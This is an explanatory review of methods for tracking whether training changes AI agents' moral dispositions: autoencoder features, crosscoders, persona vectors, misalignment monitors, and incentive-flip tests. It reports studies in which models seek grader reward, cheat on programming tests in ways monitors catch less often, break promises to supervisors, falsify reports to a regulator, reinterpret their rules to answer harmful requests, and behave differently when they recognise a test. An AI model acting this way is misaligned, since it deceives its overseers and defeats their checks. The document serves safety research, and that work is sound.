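If the general strategy carries over between tasks, then with 100 tasks it gets about 50 times as much practice as any single trick. This estimate ignores the possibility, raised by a reader of *Physics of RL*, that reasoning about the grader takes extra work on top of the skills that each task needs anyway. The essay lists other unrealistic assumptions, such as that getting better at a task in one way never helps with the other.

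The evidence so far on whether training increases reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that reward-seeking increased during the training of OpenAI's o3. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but found no increase.

Varied training helps good general strategies as well as bad ones. "Follow the rules of the post" and "do whatever the inspector will score highly" both apply to every job a guard might have. If the inspector always scores rule-following correctly, both strategies earn the same reward, so selection doesn't favour either. The outcome then depends on which was more common at the start and which the agent learns faster. If the inspector sometimes rewards breaking the rules, the second strategy earns more, and varied training would help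 it spread.

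## Following changes inside the network

An agent's conduct can stay the same while the reasons behind it change. Early in training, a guard might refuse bribes because they are small, and later because an inspector is watching. If every shift in its record has both small bribes and an inspector, its early and late episodes look alike. To notice the change, researchers have to examine what the network computes between receiving a situation and choosing an action. (The Diplomacy study couldn't show this, because it read the agent's transcripts through another model's features.)

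### What a game-playing agent responds to

For an agent that plays from screen images, a saliency map estimates how much each pixel contributed to the network's output. Researchers have often guessed an agent's strategy by looking at a few of these maps, but have seldom tested the guess. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) instead added up the pixels' contributions for each object on the screen and called the total the agent's attention to that object. They used the same images at every checkpoint, so any change in attention had to come from the network.

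The team trained agents on versions of Pong with different rewards. In one version, a second ball crossed the screen but earned nothing, and in another, hitting it also earned points. The agents attended first to the displayed scores, then to the balls, then to the opponent's paddle, and only later to their own paddle, at about the time they began to play better. After training, attention differed almost completely between 50 agents from one version and 50 from the other (a separation of 0.97 out of a maximum of 1).

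Agents that earned nothing from the second ball still paid some attention to it. To test whether this affected their play, Beylier and colleagues ran trials in which an agent could reach only one of the two balls. Agents mostly chose the ball they paid more attention to, even when the balls swapped colours, and some went for the worthless one.

An agent's attention can also reveal a weakness that its scores don't show. In Breakout, agents trained with two of the four algorithms gave about 60% of their attention to the bricks, compared with about 20% for the others. Changing the bricks' colour ruined the play of agents that relied on them and barely affected the rest. A guard that recognises inspectors by their uniforms might fail in the same way when the uniforms change.

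The method requires someone to mark the objects in advance. That is easy for balls and paddles, but a language model may respond to something that has no fixed place in its input, such as whether the user seems to be lying.

### Splitting activity into features

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, 1,536 of them in one small Qwen model. A single number rarely corresponds to a single concept. Many researchers think that networks store more concepts than they have numbers by giving each concept a direction, with only a few concepts active at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions. It turns the activity $x$ into a longer list of feature activations $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activity from them:

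$$z = f(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j + b'$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $f$ is a function that sets weak activations to zero, and $W$, $b$ and $b'$ are numbers that the autoencoder learns along with the directions. A common training objective is to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

so the autoencoder has to reproduce the activity accurately with as little feature activation as possible.

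Suppose that a guard's activity has two numbers and the autoencoder has three features: "bribe on offer" with direction (1, 0), "inspector present" with direction (0, 1), and "relative ill" with direction (0.6, 0.8). The activity (3, 4) could be 3 units of "bribe on offer" plus 4 of "inspector present", or 5 units of "relative ill". Both rebuild it perfectly, but the penalties are $7\lambda$ and $5\lambda$, so the second scores better on the objective whether or not a relative was actually ill.

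Autoencoders fitted separately to each checkpoint of the guard's training can't be compared directly, because the numbering of their features is arbitrary. Swapping features 12 and 700 throughout an autoencoder leaves its output unchanged, so feature 12 could stand for bribes at one checkpoint and for line breaks at the next. Matching features by their directions afterwards only partly solves this. An autoencoder that starts from different random weights may split a concept in two or miss it, which would look like a change in the guard.

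### One dictionary for every checkpoint

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoid the problem by using a single autoencoder for the whole training run:

1. Record the activity of the starting model and every checkpoint at the end of each prompt.
2. Pool these records and train one autoencoder on them.
3. Freeze the autoencoder and use it to encode the activity of each checkpoint.
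4. Calculate each feature's drift by subtracting its average activation in the starting model from its average activation at the last checkpoint.

Feature 12 now has the same direction at every checkpoint, so a change in its average reflects a change in the model.

They applied this to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as it learned mathematics by reinforcement learning, using 13 checkpoints 50 steps apart. The autoencoder had 12,288 features, of which 32 could be active at once. Most of the change was in about ten features. Those that grew stronger mostly concerned formatting, such as paragraph breaks, the edges of mathematical notation and the start of a new step. Those that weakened were more about the content of the problem, such as its objects and units.

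The reward required a correct answer inside a particular wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags. Du and colleagues therefore measured strict accuracy, which requires the wrapper, and lenient accuracy, which doesn't. They then added the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model's activity, without any training:

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with the wrapper |
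|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Starting model with features added | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Model after training | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

So a few directions reproduced the effect of training, which had mainly taught the model to present its answers properly. Their small lead over the trained model means little, because the published confidence intervals match a test of 120 problems, which makes the strict scores 23 and 21 correct answers, and the team reported the directions' score at the best of four strengths. At the highest strength, strict accuracy fell to zero.

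This study demonstrated a method on a mathematics task and did not test moral dispositions. But its result suggests that a model trained on a moral reward might learn the phrasing of a conscientious refusal more than any new reluctance. A shared dictionary could help detect this.

This autoencoder left about 52% of the variance in the activity unexplained, so a change in that portion could go unnoticed. The checkpoints were also too far apart to show how the main change happened. Du and colleagues describe the drift as gradual, but they report that about 86% of the strengthening took place before step 50, the second checkpoint.

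Researchers could also use a shared dictionary to compare different rewards or seeds, by pooling activity from all the runs. Du and colleagues compared four reinforcement learning algorithms this way. The features' drifts had an average rank correlation of 0.42 between algorithms, so the runs changed the model in related but far from identical ways.

### Steering and ablation

Drift shows that a feature changed along with the conduct, but not that it caused the conduct. Suppose a feature is active whenever the guard refuses a bribe. It might stand for the inspector that the guard fears, or for the lamp that inspectors carry, which the guard ignores. Researchers can test whether the feature causes the refusals by changing only that feature. In steering, they add the feature's direction to the network's activity, for instance on a shift without an inspector, and see whether the guard refuses.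 In ablation, they remove the feature on a shift with an inspector and see whether the guard accepts.

These tests can give different results for the same features. Du and colleagues identified a small set of features that seemed to support arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model cut its lenient accuracy on one set of problems from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by no more than 0.008. But raising the arithmetic features in the starting model recovered only about 0.06 of the 0.34 gain from training. The trained model relied on these features, but raising them wasn't enough to bring the starting model to the same level of skill. Ablation experiments on larger models were inconclusive.

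A successful edit can also mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), describes a counterexample that works as follows. Suppose the guard's network contains two numbers, $a$ and $b$. The number $a$ is 1 when an inspector is present and −1 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. The number $b$ is always 0 on ordinary shifts, but would make the guard refuse if it rose to 1.

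A researcher copies the activity along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from a shift with an inspector, (1, 0), to a shift without one, (−1, 0). The result is (0, 1), and the guard refuses. Neither number plays any part in the guard's ordinary refusals, even though the researcher seems to have found how it detects inspectors.

Ablation has the opposite weakness, since it can miss features that the guard uses. If the guard recognises inspectors by both their uniforms and their voices, removing either feature alone may change nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing each edit with others of the same size, checking for side effects, and using activation values that occur naturally.

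The feature that best predicts an act is not necessarily the best one for changing it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared several steering methods and tasks, and consistently found that choosing features only by their statistical association with the behaviour gave worse results than necessary.

### Features shared by two models

A shared dictionary assumes that a concept keeps the same direction throughout training. A crosscoder drops this assumption. It gives two models the same feature activations but learns a separate direction for each feature in each model:

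$$\hat{x}^A = \sum_j z_j d_j^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_j z_j d_j^B$$

The lengths of the two directions indicate which model uses the feature:

$$R_j = \frac{\|d_j^A\|}{\|d_j^A\| + \|d_j^B\|}$$

A value near 0.5 means that both models use it about equally, and a value near 1 suggests that only model A does.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that that suggestion can be wrong. The original crosscoder penalises the length of each direction. Suppose a feature with activation 1 contributes an amount $c$ to a model's activity. Training sets the length $n$ to minimise $(c - n)^2 + \lambda n$, which gives $n = c - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a contribution of 1 in the fine-tuned model gets a length of 0.75, but a contribution of 0.2 in the base model gets zero. The feature then looks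 entirely new, although the base model already had it at a fifth of the strength.

A crosscoder can also label a feature as new when it represents the same concept in the base model with a combination of other features. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat version had at least one of these problems. Keeping only the strongest activations, without penalising length, greatly reduced both problems. The improved crosscoder found features for false information, personal questions and several triggers for refusal.

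Crosscoders can compare models with different architectures. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved some features for each model, because an ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared ones. They found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions in Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B. Strengthening the Qwen feature produced propaganda, and weakening it produced franker answers about Tiananmen Square. Steering with either model's feature had almost no effect on the other model.

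The search also depends on chance, since the Chinese feature appeared with all three of the crosscoder's seeds but the American one with only two. Most of the features reserved for one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method for finding candidates to test. They also point out that when a feature is exclusive to one model, the other may still represent the same concept in another way.

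### Directions for moral traits

Researchers who already know which trait they want to follow don't need an autoencoder. Chen, Arditi and colleagues set out a simpler method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). As Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe it, the method begins with a description of a trait such as "evil" or "sycophantic". The researcher instructs the model to show the trait in some answers and its opposite in others, and a second model discards answers that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction. The persona vector is the difference between the average activity in the two sets:

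$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

Adding $v$ to a model's activity strengthens the trait and subtracting it weakens the trait. Developers can also measure how far training has moved the model along $v$.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted such vectors from 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3. The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and early vectors could still steer the finished chat model. But the vectors' directions kept changing during pretraining, and the earliest were about 73 degrees from their final versions (a cosine similarity of about 0.3).

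Steering with the vectors for evil and sycophancy became somewhat less effective during the training that followed pretraining, mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check weakened the effect only slightly more. The size of the effect measures how easily a researcher can push the model towards a trait, and it might not indicate whether the model shows that trait without steering.

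In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used trait directions to detect emergent misalignment (harmful behaviour that spreads from a narrow task). They took four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and extracted directions from each for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of correction), sycophancy and confidence. At every finetuning checkpoint, they gave each model 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activity had moved along each direction.

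They used four training datasets to learn how these movements relate to misalignment, then tested the resulting monitor on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers to a separate set of questions were misaligned, which was true of 217:

| What the monitor measured | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms among safe checkpoints |
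|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Overall size of the change in activity | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |

Seven directions for traits such as humour and formality missed 36.9%, so the choice of traits mattered. The statistical model that turned the movements into a prediction also mattered. The best result came from a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A linear formula using the same seven directions as the random forest missed 16.6%.

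The monitor gave little early warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the model's answers crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Its main advantage is that it uses fewer resources than repeatedly testing the model's answers. It needs recalibrating for some models. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint before recalibration and 16.4% of them afterwards.

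The directions also may not match the traits they are named after. The honesty direction comes from comparing a model told to be honest with one told to be dishonest, so it may partly reflect the instruction rather than the trait. How useful each trait was for detection also varied almost unpredictably between models. Nghiem and colleagues therefore advise against reading the seven measurements as separate tests of seven traits. All their runs trained models on example answers, and they leave open whether reinforcement learning moves models in the same way.

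### Whether the features are real

The strongest criticism of autoencoders comes from experiments on untrained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of language models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the randomized models. A language model described each feature from examples, and the team scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones.

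A random network still turns each word into its own consistent pattern of activity, so an autoencoder can find easily described features that respond to a single word. When the team gave each word a new random pattern every time it appeared, the description scores fell almost to chance. A description that scores well is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the concept.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a test of targeted edits, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. One version was less random than the others because its directions could move until their cosine similarity with their random starting points fell to 0.8. This allowed a similarity of up to 0.6 with a meaningful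 direction, even if the starting point was unrelated to it. Two random directions in that space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

Their test on artificial data doesn't have this weakness. They built activity from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on it. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This is a particular problem for moral dispositions, because a feature for taking bribes may be active in very few examples.

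Defenders can reply that average scores hide differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers of trained networks respond to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but they found no such trend in random networks. They also cite work in which autoencoders found much more structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones.

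Experiments have also shown that some features causally affect morally relevant conduct. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that was the most effective at steering the model towards misalignment. In the pretraining data, this feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that steering worked better after researchers discarded features whose effect on the model's output didn't match the words expected of them.

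Even so, simpler tools often do better when researchers know what they are looking for. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of how well different methods make a Llama model answer in a chosen language. A difference of averages scored 84.5 and autoencoder features scored 42.3, though the two methods acted on different layers, which may explain part of the gap. Features are more useful when nobody has thought of the trait yet. For example, Jiralerspong and Bricken found an unexpected feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

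## Testing a disposition by changing the incentives

Steering and ablation test a suspected reason by altering the network. Researchers can also leave the network alone and alter the agent's circumstances, so that its possible reasons for an act no longer point the same way. Suppose that one border guard refuses bribes because the rules forbid them, and another because inspectors reward refusals:

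| What the inspector rewards | Rule-following guard | Inspector-pleasing guard |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing bribes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Nothing, because there is no inspector | Refuses | Unclear |
| Accepting bribes and sharing them | Refuses | Accepts |

Watching ordinary shifts will never tell the two guards apart. Sending the inspector home might not either, since the second guard could keep refusing out of habit or suspect a hidden camera. A corrupt inspector makes the reasons for refusing conflict, so each guard has to act against one of them.

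Ghasemi and Crowley propose two such tests. An incentive flip reverses which behavior is rewarded, and a partner swap replaces the agents that the tested agent deals with. They would then measure "disposition retention", or how much of the disposition remains. Their paper is a roadmap, with no experiments and no formula for retention. They expect agents to keep their dispositions better if they learn among other agents and come to value their reputation. That is doubtful, because a guard that refuses bribes to protect its reputation has no reason to refuse when nobody will find out.

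If an agent plays tit for tat, a new partner can change nearly all its moves even though its strategy stays the same. After swapping partners, researchers therefore have to compare the agent's moves with those the disposition would produce with the new partner, not with its earlier moves.

The agent also has to be able to respond to the new incentives, since a guard that follows a fixed table of actions will act as before. Researchers have made this possible by giving agents a memory, training them further, instructing them in the prompt or altering their beliefs. Unlike the other methods, further training can create a new disposition as well as reveal an old one.

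### Raising the cost of helping

Someone who volunteers at a charity to impress a date will probably stop when the date leaves. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce a test that relies on conduct alone, so it could apply to people as well as machines. Animal researchers measure motivation similarly, by making an animal repeat an action 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 times for a reward and noting when it gives up.

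In the simulation, a tall agent can reach and digest every fruit. A short agent can reach only the fruit on shrubs, succeeds in grasping it 30% of the time and can digest only yellow fruit. The tall agent can't see colours, so the short agent has to show which fruit it needs by trying to pick it. Mao and colleagues counted a helping event whenever the short agent failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked it and dropped it, and the short agent ate it. To weaken the incentive to help, they put a desert between the yellow fruit and the red. The tall agent can't eat while crossing the desert, so a wider desert means a longer detour without food.

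The tall agent's reward includes a penalty for being better off than its partner:

$$r'_{\text{tall}} = r_{\text{tall}} - \beta \max(\tilde{r}_{\text{tall}} - \tilde{r}_{\text{short}},\, 0)$$

Here $\tilde{r}$ is a running total of an agent's rewards that fades by 2.5% at each step. The team trained three tall agents, with $\beta$ at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, on deserts up to 15 squares wide, then tested them on deserts up to 20 squares wide, including widths they had not encountered. The networks no longer learned during the test, but they had a memory and could adjust to each desert.

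The agent with the highest $\beta$ consistently helped more than the middle one as the desert widened, and the agent with the lowest stopped helping altogether once helping required a greater sacrifice. This shows that the test can detect a difference in the strength of a motive, but it doesn't show a difference in kind, because all three agents had the same reason to help. If a fruit is worth one point, giving one away narrows the gap by 1 at first and by a little less at each later step, for a total of 40. Ignoring discounting, and as long as the tall agent stays ahead, the gift reduces its penalty by up to 30 points when $\beta$ is 0.75 and by up to 10 when $\beta$ is 0.25.

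A selfish motive can also be strong. A guard that helps travellers only because it earns 10 points for each one will keep helping until the penalty for helping reaches 10 points. A guard that gets no reward but cares about travellers, and values helping one at 6 points, will stop when the penalty reaches 6. Raising the penalty would therefore make the selfish guard look more moral, and only removing its reward would correct that impression.

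An agent may also persist because it ignores costs in general. Mao and colleagues therefore call one agent's behaviour more moral than another's only if that agent is less sensitive to the cost of the moral act and still responds sensibly to the cost of morally neutral acts. They had not run the neutral comparison, so they declined to draw conclusions about the agents' moral cognition. They also thought the agents would probably not act differently if the short agent were gone.

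Two other features of the experiment make the results harder to interpret. A wide desert takes longer to cross, so even an equally willing agent has time to help fewer times per episode. With only one agent for each value of $\beta$, some of the difference could also come from chance in training.

### When the reward stops

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) stopped rewarding a learner for helping another agent. In their simulation, a caregiver rewards the learner when the other agent reaches its goal, which that agent can do only if the learner moves a boulder out of the way. After 2,400 episodes the caregiver leaves, and the learner continues learning without the reward.

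An ordinary reinforcement learning agent soon stopped helping once the rewards ended. The same happened in a simpler task, where the caregiver gave the agent 0.4 points for reaching a green square and the agent lost 0.045 points for each step forward. Without the reward, moving toward the square only loses points, so the best policy is to stay put.

A second agent had trained an internal model to predict the caregiver's rewards. When the caregiver left, the agent rewarded itself with the model's predictions and kept helping in new surroundings because it still had an incentive. A value learned this way depends on the internal model's accuracy, however. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal model for the simpler task on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose while it reached the square less often. It had learned to walk in loops for which the faulty model predicted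 high rewards.

The experiment also shows why continued helping is weak evidence when an agent can no longer learn. If Rong and Kleiman-Weiner had stopped all learning when the caregiver left, the ordinary agent would have kept helping too.

### Putting a number on retention

The obvious measure of retention is the rate of the good act after the change, divided by the rate before. But the result depends on whether one counts good acts or bad ones. Suppose that two guards work under an incentive flip:

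| | Refusals before | Refusals after | Share of refusals kept | Increase in bribes taken | Fall in log-odds of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 90% | 80% | 89% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Guard B | 50% | 40% | 80% | 20% | 0.41 |

Guard A kept a larger share of its refusals than guard B, but its bribe-taking doubled while guard B's rose by a fifth. Which guard changed more in relative terms therefore depends on whether we count refusals or bribes. The log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, avoid this problem because counting bribes instead of refusals reverses the sign of the change but not its size. By this measure, guard A changed more on either count.

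A retention score also needs a comparison with agents that never had the disposition. If guards without moral training also take twice as many bribes after the flip, guard A's change may have little to do with its moral training. When agents are trained further under the new incentive, the score also depends on how long that incentive has lasted, which a single figure may not show.

### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

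Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tracked a language model's good conduct while training worked against it. They first gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b character training, which teaches a model to follow a set of values or rules as its own. The rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer six particular cheeses. The last two were easy to measure because the original model didn't have these preferences. The character training used synthetic documents about the rules, then example answers, and finally reinforcement learning with another model as the judge.

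The researchers then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, while penalising it for answering the same requests in plain form. They tested it on rewritten requests that were not in the training data. Without character training, harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The character-trained models reached 60% by then, but after 120 steps the rates were about the same, so whether character training seems to offer protection depends on when the models are tested.

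Even the protection at the halfway point may only reflect that the character-trained models started with fewer harmful answers than the original, rather than any resistance to the new reward. Under the simple equation for how a trait spreads by selection, the log-odds of a behaviour rise at a constant speed while its reward advantage stays the same. The original model's log-odds rose by 3.96 in 60 steps. A model that started at 2.8% and changed at the same speed would reach 60% in that time. The equation is a rough guide to real training, but it also predicts that the two rates nearly meet later.

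Two variations are evidence against a specific effect of the rule about harm. Character training without that rule slowed the rise in harmful answers about as much. Continuing to reward the rules on some of the other prompts slowed the rise further, but harmful answers still reached 65% by step 120.

The models differed more in the reasoning they wrote before answering. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models wrote that the rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made blade was only a small weapon. The original model, after the same training, did this before 34% of its harmful answers, and it often treated the request as an ordinary problem to solve. Khursheed and colleagues conclude that the character-trained models reinterpret their rules rather than forget them.

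Part of that gap may come from the training method. The example answers came from a model instructed to consider the rules as it reasoned, so training taught the character-trained models to mention them. A model with that habit has to find a way around the rules in its reasoning before it gives a harmful answer. Whatever the cause, the rules still affected what the models wrote after they had mostly stopped affecting the models' behaviour. Reminding the models of the rules, in the instructions or at the start of their reasoning, did not come close to restoring their earlier refusals.

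In another experiment, the team trained models on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat. On another set of impossible tasks, all three monitor models caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats than of the original model's.

Some of the character survived in situations the new reward didn't cover. After learning to cheat at programming, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on written tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by its number of grateful phrases. After training on harmful requests, they lied barely more than before, while the original model lied more. Most of their taste in cheese survived both kinds of training. Their preference for America often faded, even though neither reward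 opposed it. So when a preference fades under a reward that opposes it, that opposition isn't necessarily the cause.

Explaining the rules made little difference to the results. One version gave no reasons, another presented the rules as binding because they were in the model's constitution, and a third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. However, each version had only one run of character training, and all the experiments used a single 20-billion-parameter model. The pressure was also unusually strong, since the rewritten requests made up half of each training batch.

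### Giving a morally trained model a bad role

In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) trained three language models to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat. One reward was just the game's payoff, another added the moral rewards that earlier researchers had used for single moves, and a third added a language model's score, from 0 to 4, for the quality of the moral reasoning.

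The reasoning score was inspired by *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026), which trained a small model to apply a chosen moral theory to dilemmas. On dilemmas outside the training data, the model's alignment score (from 0 to 1) rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for duty-based ethics. This is good evidence that the training carried over to new cases. But the test prompts deliberately left out anything that might interfere with the model's choice, so they could not show whether the model would keep applying the theory under pressure.

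Singh supplied the pressure with five instructions that gave the model an adverse role or told it to disregard ethics. In each of 30 stories, the model had to choose between four actions, which Singh had rated from 0 to 1 for harm, deception and similar faults. The table shows how much the average rating of the chosen actions rose under these instructions, so lower numbers are better:

| Reward in training | Gemma 2, 27B | Gemma 2, 9B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
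|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.162 | 0.180 | 0.046 |
| Game payoff only | 0.153 | 0.134 | 0.071 |
| Payoff and moral acts | 0.032 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Payoff and moral reasoning | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.027 |

Moral training clearly helped the largest model. It also appeared to help the smaller Gemma model, though this result is less certain. The differences for Llama could be due to chance.

In a larger test of the 27-billion-parameter model, Singh used 205 stories and five seeds, and put adverse roles into a quarter of the training episodes. The rise was 0.175 for the untrained model, 0.045 with the reward for moral acts and 0.030 with the reward for moral reasoning. It was 0.168 for a model that met the same roles but received random rewards. Practice with adverse roles was therefore not enough by itself to produce the smaller rise, at least in the comparison with the reward for moral reasoning,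 which the random reward matched in range and frequency.

The success of the reward for moral acts is harder to explain. Because the model already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds, this reward applied to only 10 of 3,040 training responses. For nearly all of its training, the model received the same rewards as one trained on the payoff alone, and payoff-only training had hardly helped in the smaller test. Singh suggests that rare rewards can still push the model in a consistent direction. Training with an equally rare reward that has no moral content would test this idea, but Singh did not run that comparison.

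The trained model was more robust, but its accuracy fell from 78% to 66.5% on a separate set of 200 moral questions without any adverse role. This raises the same doubt as the missing comparison in the helping experiment, because a model that had become generally rigid would also resist bad instructions. Giving the trained model a harmless role, such as a shopkeeper who is thrifty but fair, would help show whether it still follows instructions that don't conflict with ethics.

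Roles based on well-known fictional characters remained effective. In the larger test, two such characters that were absent from training raised the score of the model trained on moral reasoning from 0.045 to between 0.15 and 0.17, whereas a generic fictional role left it almost unchanged, at 0.048. It is debatable how bad this is, because a model that chooses what the character would choose may be playing the part well without having taken on the character's disposition. But if the model were handling real medicine or money, the harm would be the same whether or not it was acting.

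### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

Reward-seeking is difficult to test because a model disposed to seek its grader's approval behaves the same as one disposed to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To distinguish the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed a model's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals that described what a grader rewards. The documents never showed a model acting on this information, so the trained model had no example to copy.

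Teaching the model one belief is not enough to identify its motive. Suppose it learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in code, and starts using them. It may want to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too. One model that the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. It read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

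The team therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite pairs of beliefs. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a feature $f$ and another authority prefers its opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in how often the two copies produce the feature:

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

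The gap is 1 if both copies simply side with the grader and −1 if both side with the other authority. The team mostly reported the gap in log-odds to compare common and rare features fairly.

To check the method, they trained three versions of a model to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version meant to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because its training had not fully worked. The method also worked on a model that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained to cheat on tests. For one feature of programming style, its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second cheating model's gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, which fits Redwood's impression that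 it had learned to cheat less deeply.

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of programming style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its preferences between the other authorities changed much less, so it was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

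A further experiment concerned honesty. To complete a programming task, the model needed a tool that it had to promise its supervisor not to use. The table shows how often it promised and then used the tool anyway:

| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
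| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

In a second test, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator, the late checkpoint's behavior also depended far more than the early one's on what the grader supposedly wanted.

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so believing that the grader wanted the task done barely changed its behavior. It seems to have acted from the start as if finishing the task was what counted. When it believed that the grader wanted honesty, it kept 91% of its promises. The gap between the two conditions measures how much the model follows what it believes the grader wants. The 91% doesn't show a commitment to honesty, since a model with that commitment would keep its promises under both beliefs.

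Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations for the increase and found that none adequately accounted for it. One was that later checkpoints may have been better at recalling what they had read, since they mentioned the documents more often in their reasoning, and nearly always the parts about the grader. But remembering the grader's wishes while ignoring everyone else's may itself be part of reward-seeking.

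It is less certain whether the results apply to other models. All four checkpoints come from a single run, and Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that other training setups could differ. Each setting also relied on one copy per belief. When the team repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the results differed by no more than 6 points, but the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, advises developers to test checkpoints during training as well as the finished model.

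### When the model recognises the test

Stating the grader's wishes in the prompt would take much less compute than training dozens of copies of a model. But a conflict between a grader and a user looks like a test, and a model that recognises this may choose whatever it thinks the testers want to see. In one transcript published by Højmark and colleagues, a model decided to side with users because graders would reward that. In another, a model decided that the grader's stated preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code in the style that users preferred.

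Recognition can do worse than lower a score, because it can reverse a trend. Suppose that a guard would accept 40% of bribes early in training and 60% later, but refuses whenever it realises that a shift is a test. If it recognises 25% of tests early on and 75% later, the measured rates are

$$0.75 \times 40\% = 30\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.25 \times 60\% = 15\%$$

The guard would seem to have become twice as honest while in fact becoming more corrupt.

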